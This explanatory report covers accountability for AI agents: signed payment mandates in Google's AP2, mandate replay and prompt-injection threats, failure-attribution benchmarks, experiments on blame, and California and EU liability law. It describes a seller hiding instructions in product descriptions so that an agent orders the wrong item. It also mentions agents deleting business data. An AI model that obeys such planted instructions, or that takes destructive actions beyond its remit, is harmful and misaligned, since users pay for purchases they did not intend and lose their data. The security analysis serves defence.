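Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed grants to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of signed authorisation, called mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy the items in an order. A payment mandate proves to the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for the order.

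If the user is present, they see the finished order and approve both mandates. The screen showing the order must not depend on a language model, which reduces the risk that the agent will misdescribe the purchase. If the user will be absent, they approve "open" mandates with limits. Once the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. The open mandates identify this key, so another agent cannot use them.

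In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent buys a pair of limited-edition trainers for an absent user:

| Document | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Agent's provider, for the user | One pair of gold trainers, women's size 9, from one named shop |
| Open payment mandate | Agent's provider, for the user | Up to $200, to that shop, for that purchase |
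| Order | Shop | The trainers for $199, with 30-day returns |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Hash of the order |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | The same hash, $199 and the card to charge |
| Checkout receipt | Shop | Hash of the closed checkout mandate, and whether the order succeeded |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Hash of the closed payment mandate, and whether the payment succeeded |

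The open mandates expire after an hour. Users can set other limits, such as a choice of several shops, a range of dates, or a monthly payment with a total budget.

The hash ties the authorisation to the purchase. If C is the order with the shop's signature and H is the hash function, both closed mandates contain

h = H(C)

If the shop changes the colour or the price, the mandates no longer match the order. Someone who steals the payment mandate cannot use it to pay for a different order if the payment companies check the hash. The shop's signature is part of C. In UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which covers using AP2 with a related shopping protocol, the agent's side signs data that includes the shop's signature, so each side has evidence of what the other agreed to.

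### What a mandate proves in a dispute

If the user complains, an investigator can collect the mandates and receipts, check every signature and recompute the hashes. AP2 states that the information can then serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. How much that helps depends on the complaint:

| Complaint | What the documents can show |
|---|---|
| The shop sent silver trainers | The shop signed an order for gold ones |
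| The agent paid $250 | The limit was $200, so the payment companies should have refused |
| The user wanted a men's size | The approved mandate specifies a women's size |
| The same trainers were cheaper elsewhere | The purchase was within the limits |

In the last two cases, the user may have a reasonable complaint even if all the documents are in order. The agent may have misheard the size and the user may have approved it without reading, as people often do with permission prompts.

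In the sample, the key that signed the open mandates belongs to the agent's provider, not the user, so the signature proves only that the provider vouched for the user's consent. A user who denies having agreed may then be in a dispute with the company whose agent made the mistake, and that company controls the evidence, as Tesla does with its crash data. AP2 permits the provider to sign if the shop and the payment companies trust it to obtain the user's consent. Alternatively, the user's wallet can sign with a credential from another issuer, such as a bank.

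AP2 does not determine who should bear the loss. Its specification leaves out procedures for resolving disputes and rules on how long to keep the documents. It also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so version 0.2 would not cover the hotel agent in the Vienna example.

### Reusing a mandate

A mandate with a valid signature can still be dangerous if it is used twice. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) examined this problem in AP2's first version in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. They point out that it can happen without an attacker, because an agent that receives no answer may resend its request and the shop may charge the user twice. Someone could also copy a mandate from a log and redirect it to another shop.

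They propose a checkpoint between agents and shops with two extra checks. To stop redirection, the mandate contains a hash of its context:

h = H(task ‖ agent ‖ shop ‖ scope)

The checkpoint recomputes the hash from the request it receives and refuses the request if the two hashes differ. To prevent a request from being repeated, each mandate also contains a single-use number. The checkpoint looks up the number and marks it as used in a single step, so two requests with the same number cannot both succeed, even if they arrive together.

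In a simulation with 5,000 requests, the checkpoint stopped every attack and rejected no legitimate request. A system that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped no attacks, as expected, because the researchers built it without either of the checkpoint's two checks. The more useful findings are that both checks are necessary and that they take only about 3.8 milliseconds each time at 10,000 transactions a second. The simulation does not show how the checkpoint would perform with real shops and payment companies, and anyone who took control of the checkpoint could defeat the protection.

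Version 0.2 of AP2 addresses part of the problem by barring the agent from signing a second order under the same open mandate until it has received a rejection of the first. Ordinary code, not the language model, has to enforce this rule. But AP2 allows the payment companies to reject overlapping mandates without requiring them to. If the agent's safeguard fails and nobody else checks, a user who authorised one $200 purchase could end up with two.

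### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, identified 48 possible threats to version 0.2 of AP2. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one of the five arrangements of agents and services they studied. No complete public version of AP2 was available, so they built their own test system and used it to demonstrate attacks covering all eight.

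In one of the high-risk threats, a hostile seller hides instructions in a product description, which can lead the agent to put the wrong item in the order before anybody signs. This attack is known as prompt injection. The resulting mandate has valid signatures but does not reflect what the user wanted. Aviv and colleagues scored this threat 7.2 out of 10, where high risk begins at 7. Reuse of a mandate scored 6.3 with one shopping agent and 6.7 with several, since several agents could use the same authorisation at once. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement, so small differences mean little.

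AP2's documentation says that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection. It treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. These limits protect the user quite well in the trainers example, where the agent may buy only one product from one shop for at most $200. They offer less protection when the user gives the agent wide discretion, which people will often want to do because choosing is part of the work they are delegating.

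Aviv and colleagues note that a user may approve a purchase from an online marketplace while a hidden seller supplies the goods, the price and the evidence for any dispute. If the seller made a mistake, the mandate would identify the marketplace but not the seller.

### Standards still in draft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to address agent identity in February 2026. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents, limit their access and link their actions to people. They also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a user, and how to keep tamper-proof logs. NIST accepted comments until 2 April.

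Booth and colleagues were considering existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, and did not propose a new one. The project is supposed to produce a practical guide based on commercially available products. It would start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This narrower scope makes the project more manageable, but it postpones the booking company's problem in the Vienna example, where neither side controls the other's software or logs.

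NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a conference session on 10 November. At the session, Galluzzo, one of the concept paper's four authors, was to explain what NIST had learned from the responses. The announcement still described the demonstration project as planned.

Technical standards for delegation chains are also unfinished. *AI Identity* reported in April that no widely used token carried a verifiable record of a whole chain, and that AIMS, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), was at an early stage. AP2 links its open and closed mandates with a format called Delegate SD-JWT, which is itself an individual's draft from 2026. Two working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, will develop AP2 further. Companies that adopt signed delegation now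 may have to change their systems later.

### Privacy and dependence on identity providers

An identity provider that confirms every grant can learn a great deal about its users. In the Vienna example, it could see that the traveller's agent had contacted a railway and several hotels. South and colleagues warn that a provider could combine records of such contacts into a detailed profile. Using a different pseudonym for each service would make it harder for the services to combine their data, but the provider would still know who was behind each pseudonym.

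Verifiable credentials, a W3C standard, offer more privacy because the holder can present a signed credential directly to a service, without involving the provider each time, and can reveal only the parts the service needs. AP2's mandates work similarly. If a user allows an agent to buy from five shops, the agent can show each shop only its own entry. The two mandates also go to different parties, and an investigator can use the hash to match them in a dispute.

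A service still has to find out whether the user has withdrawn a grant. If it asks the provider every time, the provider learns when and where the agent is active. Grants that expire within minutes reduce the need to ask, but an agent that works overnight has to keep getting new ones. A sensible compromise might be short-lived grants for payments and longer ones for harmless tasks such as reading timetables.

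Relying on a few providers is also a practical risk. If one of them has an outage or closes a user's account, all the agents that depend on it may stop working. AP2 allows further concentration by letting one company play several roles, or even all of them. A company that supplied the agent, the approval screen and the payment service would produce much of the evidence about its own conduct. Credentials from several issuers would spread the risk. However, South and colleagues note that OpenID Connect has better-tested tools for withdrawing and renewing permissions, and they expect a mixture of OpenID Connect and such credentials to be the most practical.

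### Authority without good judgement

The hardest objection to answer is that even a perfect grant does not ensure that an agent will use it well. An agent with €400 to spend can book a terrible hotel for €390, and every signature will be valid. The usual reply is that the grant at least limits the loss to €400. That is an advantage over lending the agent a credit card, and it holds even if the agent is unreliable.

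A signed grant protects less well when the possible harm cannot be capped at a sum of money. A programmer who lets an agent edit an important file also lets it introduce mistakes, and a physician cannot cap the harm from a wrong diagnosis in euros. For such tasks, the grant needs other safeguards too, such as a delay before anything irreversible happens or a competent person who checks the result.

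Companies may also wrongly treat the user's signature as an admission of fault. A traveller who signed for "hotels in Vienna, up to €150" authorised a range of bookings, but did not choose the specific room the agent booked, which might be above a nightclub. If the company that built the agent could escape blame by showing the signed authorisation, the traveller would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. The signature shows which risks the traveller formally accepted, but not whether they understood those risks, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires, or whether the agent was competent enough to be offered to the traveller.

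## Experiments on tracing failure and assigning blame

A signed grant or a detailed log can show which agent acted and on whose authority. If several agents worked on a task and the result was harmful, someone must still find out which action caused the harm, and people must then decide who is responsible. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately. In some experiments, language models read the logs of failed tasks and try to identify the agent and the step at fault, which is called failure attribution. In others, people read about a harmful event and divide the blame.

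### Finding the decisive error in a log

Research on failure attribution began with the Who&When benchmark. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. The benchmark contains 184 logs in which teams of AI agents failed to answer a practical question, such as one that required searching the web. Three experts each labelled a third of the logs. For each log, they named the one agent and one step they judged responsible for the failure, explained their choice, and noted any doubts. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, so they discussed those cases until they agreed and then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total.

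The experts were looking for the "decisive error", which the paper defines by what would have happened otherwise. Let τ be the failed run and τ(i,t) the same run after someone corrects agent i's mistake at step t. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The experts did not rerun the tasks with the mistakes corrected, so the labels depend on their judgement of what would have happened.

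The language model GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the decisive step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Random guessing would have identified about 21% of the agents and 12% of the steps. In logs of more than 90 steps, the model found almost none of the decisive steps.

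The results were more useful when combined. Across all the logs of one hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That could help a developer decide what to repair first, but would not help much in a dispute about a single accident.

### The best results of 2026

Tracing failures was difficult partly because the logs showed what each agent had written but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimated that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with each agent's instructions and inputs. With these full records and the correct answer to the task, a program that could search the log found 65.9% of the responsible agents and 30.3% of the decisive steps. Without the inputs and the description of the system,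 it found only about 17% of the steps. Letting the program rerun the system from a suspect step raised the share of decisive steps it found to 33.3%.

Newer methods have improved on these approaches. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) traced how an error spreads from one step to the next before assigning blame. It beat the best earlier step scores on the two halves of Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) achieved the highest step accuracy in all five of its test settings, with relative gains of up to 37.5%, and used far less text. Newer language models also help. In *DeFA* (2026), the simple method of reading one step at a time found 27.2% of the decisive steps in Who&When.

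Scores can be much higher on artificial failures, in which researchers insert an error and therefore know where it is. The largest collection, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 of them. *ReCast* (2026) inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. This removes much of the human judgement from the labels, but inserted errors can be easy to spot from their wording alone. For *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately. It still found the error in all 311 runs of one system, while the language model GPT-4.1 found 58.8%.

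Xu and Gao also trained language models on these labels. The models scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. They had apparently learned to locate the error by where the agent's written reasoning stopped. On another benchmark, which mixes artificial and natural failures, the word classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3%. But on the natural failures alone, the classifier found 20% of the errors and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%.

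In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested five language models on failures caused by inserted errors and on natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. The best model found 97.2% of the inserted errors, but none found more than 24.3% of the decisive steps in the natural failures. Zhu and Pu had cut the middle out of long inputs, which probably lowered the scores on the natural failures.

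| Test | Kind of failure | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Natural, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *DeFA*, reading step by step | Natural, outputs only | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | Natural | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and reruns | Natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zhu and Pu, highest of five models | Natural, long inputs shortened | 41.7% | 24.3% |
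| Xu and Gao, GPT-4.1 | Natural | Not tested | 54.5% |
| Zhu and Pu, highest of five models | Artificial | 97.7% | 97.2% |

The tests differ in the length of their logs and in other ways, so the table is not a ranking. It suggests that a full record helps a great deal but is not enough. A program that finds a third of the decisive steps can give an investigator some places to look, but its answer would be poor evidence against the company that runs the accused agent. Experts do not fully agree either. Chen and colleagues' labellers initially had agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

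### Two mistakes and one harm

Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone understood the log perfectly. In an invented example, a clinic uses two agents to order medicine. The ordering agent copies a prescription for 10 mg as 100 mg. The checking agent is supposed to compare the order with the prescription, but it reads only the ordering agent's summary and approves the order. The patient takes the medicine and falls ill.

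A structural causal model describes such a case with variables, arrows that show which variables influence which, and an equation for each effect. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, proposed using these models to work out who is accountable for what an automated system does. In the clinic, let W be 1 if the ordering agent writes the wrong dose, S be 1 if the checking agent skips the comparison, and H be 1 if the patient falls ill. The patient falls ill only if both agents make their mistakes:

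H = W × S

On the day of the accident, W and S were both 1, so H was 1. To find out what would have happened if the ordering agent had copied the dose correctly, an investigator removes any arrows leading into W, sets W to 0, keeps the background conditions the same and recalculates. H is then 0 × 1 = 0. Setting S to 0 instead gives H = 1 × 0 = 0. Either correction would have prevented the harm, so both mistakes are decisive.

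The benchmarks nevertheless require a single culprit, and their rules for choosing one differ. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the ordering agent is responsible because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would name the checking agent, because the order could still be corrected until that agent missed the error. A program that always followed one rule would get this case wrong under the other. Choosing between the rules means deciding how far an agent may rely on a later check, which depends on the agents' duties and cannot be determined from the log. A jury can divide fault, as the one in the Benavides trial did between the driver and Tesla.

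The test gives a stranger result when either of two mistakes is enough to cause the harm, because changing one action at a time makes neither mistake decisive. Suppose that the ordering agent orders an overdose and the packing agent also encloses a medicine to which the patient is allergic. Correcting only one mistake would still leave the patient harmed by the other. Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids this result by correcting the later actions as well. The ordering agent's mistake then becomes decisive, but the packing agent avoids blame merely because it acted second.

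### Using a causal model to decide what to log

Designers can also use a causal model to work out what an investigator will need. Suppose both of the clinic's agents made mistakes because they relied on the same faulty dosage table. Correcting the table would have prevented both mistakes, but a log of only the agents' actions would not reveal the table's role. The log should therefore include anything that can influence more than one actor, such as a shared data source or a software update.

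Kacianka and colleagues apply this reasoning to a drone that crashes in bad weather, when its pilot has no permission to fly. In their model, the weather influences the pilot's decision, permission influences the take-off, and both weather and permission affect the visibility limit for the flight. To measure the pilot's effect on the crash, an investigator has to rule out any connection between the pilot's decision and the crash through a common cause. The only possible connection of this kind passes through the visibility limit. Because two arrows meet there, the path is blocked unless the investigator conditions on the limit. The researchers conclude that the drone needs to log only the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash.

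That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that bad weather cannot itself bring down a drone. If it can, the weather is a common cause of the pilot's decision and the crash, and the log needs to include it. A court would also want a record of the permission, because the permission determines whether the pilot broke a rule. But designers using this method have to state their assumptions, so others can notice a missing arrow in the model.

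Zhu and Pu tested how the choice of log fields affects the ability to trace failures. In their artificial failures, one component of a system selected the wrong record, and the mistake became visible only several steps later. When they removed the content of the decisions from the logs, none of the five models located any of the errors. Removing the provenance, which linked each selection to an actual record, lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points. When the logs contained only fields that two common monitoring standards can express, the models still detected nearly every failure but located its source in at most 0.5% of cases.

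The models also often named an origin when the evidence was insufficient. Zhu and Pu created pairs of failures with different origins but identical logs, and told the models to abstain if they could not identify a single origin. On the more detailed logs, two models named an origin every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases, and in none after the researchers told it to rule out the alternatives first. An investigator who uses such a program should check whether it ever answers "I don't know".

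Records are often more complete for some people than for others. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Uber's developers had disabled the car's emergency braking, and the safety driver did not notice the pedestrian in time. *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018) treats people as responsible for a component if they know about it and can correct what it does. Kacianka and Pretschner point out that the driver's actions are the easiest to prove, because there was a video and the driver's own testimony, and that it is much harder to establish what Uber did and when it knew of the problem. An investigation that follows the best evidence may therefore blame the person nearest the accident, which can create a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it.

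### Dividing causality between a person and an AI

People who agree on the facts still have to decide how much each cause matters. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied this in five online experiments with British and American participants. Participants read a short story in which an AI system and a user, Henry Brown, both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the AI system and the user from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and how far each could have foreseen the outcome.

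In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the accounts. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causality and Brown 42. The ratings of Brown had a standard deviation of 33, so people disagreed widely about his causal role even though the story made clear what he had done.

The second study varied the AI's autonomy, with 52 to 56 people in each of three conditions. The third, with 160 people, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the accounts. The effect size here is the average difference between each participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

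| Story | Causality, person | Causality, AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders the AI to hack, and it obeys | 82 | 62 | 0.52 |
| Person asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 0.69 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 0.58 |
| AI orders the person to hack, and the person obeys | 84 | 56 | 0.67 |
| AI asks for money, and the person decides to hack | 93 | 27 | About 1.8 |

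The paper prints a much smaller effect size for causality in the last story, but its own test statistic implies about 1.8.

Participants blamed an AI far less than a person for following orders. An AI that obeyed an order to hack received an average blame rating of 47, while a person who obeyed the same order from an AI received 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less free to refuse.

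They also conclude that the AI's autonomy affects how people divide causality. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the first two stories differ in more than autonomy. Brown is a "malicious user" who orders a crime in the first story but makes an innocent request in the second, so people may have rated him lower in the second because he had done nothing wrong. The second and third stories are a better test, since Brown is innocent in both, and the extra autonomy made no significant difference to causality ratings between them.

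Two further studies, with 160 people each, varied the other parties in the story. Adding a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests lowered the ratings for Brown but hardly changed those for the AI. In the other study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the story with the innocent request, Brown's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although he had done the same thing. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants did not have to lower his rating to assign causality to both parts. If investigators respond the same way, a log that lists ten components could make the user look less responsible than one that lists a single "AI system".

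Different groups read different versions of a story, so these experiments can show that changing the story changes people's judgements, but not which judgement is correct. All the versions describe the same kind of crime, and each states as fact what a court would have to establish from disputed evidence.

### Where the fault goes when the AI cannot bear any

When people rate each party's blame separately, they can blame an AI heavily without changing anyone else's share. A jury, however, has to divide a fixed total among parties who can pay, which excludes an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the AI's share. The researchers registered their main questions and predictions in advance and recruited 199 Americans online. Each participant judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful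 weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data.

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI, and the deployer (the company that provided the AI). The researchers then told them an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). Participants who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to do so.

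Three participants began with the same division of fault in the manuscript case and then moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first of them gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The next scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The last moved fault onto the victim and the user, and even reduced the deployer's share. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or user. If a is the AI's original share and Δ is the change in a party's share, the leakage is

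L = Δ(victim) + Δ(user) = a − Δ(deployer)

For the last participant, this is 15 + 10 = 25 percentage points. By this measure, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73%. The measure assumes that the deployer should answer for everything the AI did, much as an employer does for an employee. One participant agreed, writing that "its creator should bear the burden". But many people would think it fair to increase everyone's share in proportion, which is also how American courts commonly redistribute the share of a party that cannot pay. By that standard, fault leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

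The lower figure seems safer. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, in which the deployer, by design, did not contribute to the harm. It would be odd to expect participants to move all the fault to a company that had done nothing wrong. The experiment also had no group that answered the same question twice without the AI being removed, so some participants may have changed their answers for other reasons. Even so, 27% is enough to matter to victims, because in many places they receive less compensation when they are assigned more of the fault.

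In the last part of the study, participants saw how their percentages would translate into money. Some learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies victims any compensation if they bear at least half the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people would adjust their findings to get the result they preferred. They rarely did, with answers crossing the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not heard of such a rule. Pooling the four rules gave a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victims' favour (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

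These participants read a paragraph and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, see the evidence tested and have to persuade one another. Discussion might reduce the leakage if somebody objected to it, or increase it if a confident juror blamed the victim. After learning about the 50% rule, one participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the same reasons as before, which would be harder to do in a discussion with other jurors.

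## Laws on logging and liability in California and the European Union

Some participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment assigned fault to an AI system until the researchers told them that it was not a legal person. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from shifting blame in a similar way by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Union has concentrated more on evidence. Its AI Act will require certain systems to keep logs, and its new Product Liability Directive lets courts order manufacturers to disclose such records. California's rule does little for a victim who cannot prove what happened. Logs can help with that proof, but they do not by themselves oblige anyone to pay.

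### The defence that California abolished

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

That argument would have relied on an older doctrine. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A careless defendant can still escape liability if an independent cause broke the causal link between the breach and the injury. For example, someone who leaves a trench unfenced may not have to pay if a stranger deliberately pushes a passer-by into it. A company could have tried to argue that its AI agent was a similar independent cause.

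The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without properly testing how it handles roadworks. At an unmarked road closure, the software accelerates instead of stopping, and the car injures a pedestrian. The company cannot defend itself by pointing to the software's "decision". But the pedestrian still has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

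The law explicitly allows other defences. The company could dispute causation, for instance by showing that the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway because its brakes had failed. It could argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. It could also try to reduce its share of the damages by blaming the car's manufacturer for leaving out a manual override.

Foreseeability will probably cause the most difficulty. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, yet the final text allows evidence about foreseeability. A defendant might argue that nobody could have known what the agent would do, instead of arguing that the agent did it by itself. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact sequence of events was, so the new wording should not help a company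 that loses a database after letting an agent delete databases. It might help a company whose agent causes a kind of harm that nobody has seen before.

Baker Botts stresses in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* that the statute does not create strict liability, which is liability without fault. A company that took reasonable care can still win, and the victim then bears the loss. This leaves part of Matthias's responsibility gap open.

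### Arguments in the legislature

In *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so if defendants could blame it, victims would get nothing and developers would have less reason to be careful. The institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot blame the dog. California treats dog owners more harshly than the bill treats AI companies, because an owner is liable for a bite even without negligence or any reason to think the dog was dangerous.

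The institute also wanted to spare victims a long wait, noting that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the version of the bill that the Senate considered in June 2025. They accepted its purpose but feared that judges might read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. A defendant might need such evidence to show that someone else was at fault. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case and defendants could still rebut it. Legislators nevertheless added an explicit guarantee on 2 September. The Children's Advocacy Institute wrote that this removed the opposition, and the votes support that. According to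 LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the Assembly had passed the earlier version 70 to 1, before the Senate passed the final version 38 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 78 to 0.

People also disagreed about whether the law would increase litigation. The institute expected fewer motions and appeals and earlier settlements. The Senate's budget committee warned that plaintiffs might file suits they would otherwise have dropped, at a cost to the courts of about $10,500 a day in staff time. Both could be right if the law led to more but shorter cases.

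Legislators acted before the defence had been used much. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, and the California Assembly's analysis called it untested. After the law took effect, the law firm Baker Botts used an example from Canada to show a defendant trying the argument. The law's effect may remain hard to see in court decisions, because lawyers have little reason to raise a defence that a statute forbids.

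### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada then refused the reduction because its policy required passengers to apply before travelling.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer, and that the answer had included a link to the correct policy. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

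Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called the argument remarkable. News reports often attribute his words to the airline. Air Canada had not explained why it should escape liability for a chatbot, so Rivers did not have to answer a developed case for treating one as a separate party. A small-claims ruling also does not bind other courts.

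The case was easier to decide than most accidents with agents. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, so he had a record of the advice that the airline didn't control. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and no other company was involved. After the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, a tribunal that refused to blame the agent would still have had to decide which of four companies to hold responsible.

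### Logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and marking exams, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

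| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

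Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. A company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Amendments in 2026 gave companies more time to comply. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Before these dates, the Act may not require anyone to keep a log that would record an accident.

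Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for, not what they must contain. They should help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor how it works. The Act lists required contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not require an equivalent of the field in European order records that names the decision-maker. A provider could probably comply with a log that shows what an agent did but not under whose authority.

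In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes a more demanding standard. For every action in the log, an auditor should be able to determine which limits applied, where the software checked them, what the check found and what happened next. To allow this, developers would translate each legal duty, such as human oversight under Article 14, into a limit that software enforces before, during or after an action, or by asking a person. In a simulated purchasing task, the software allowed no violations of its strict limits when those limits were written exactly. Violations returned when Besanson introduced errors into the limits or their enforcement. Besanson accepts that this does not guarantee compliance, because someone may have misread the law when translating it.

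Article 14 requires designers to enable overseers to understand a system's abilities and limits and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that this awareness will not be enough. The deployer's duty under Article 26 to give overseers training and real authority may do more good. An employer would then find it harder to appoint someone who can watch but not intervene, and an investigator could ask for evidence that the overseers were prepared for the job.

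### Evidence under the Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The Directive lets individuals claim compensation from a manufacturer for injuries and for damage to private property or data, without proving that anyone was careless. It makes clear that software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, is a product.

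The claimant must still prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. With AI, the manufacturer is likely to hold most of the evidence. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require a company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so handing over millions of raw log entries might not be enough.

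Article 10 makes some facts easier to prove by telling courts when to presume them:

| The court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence |
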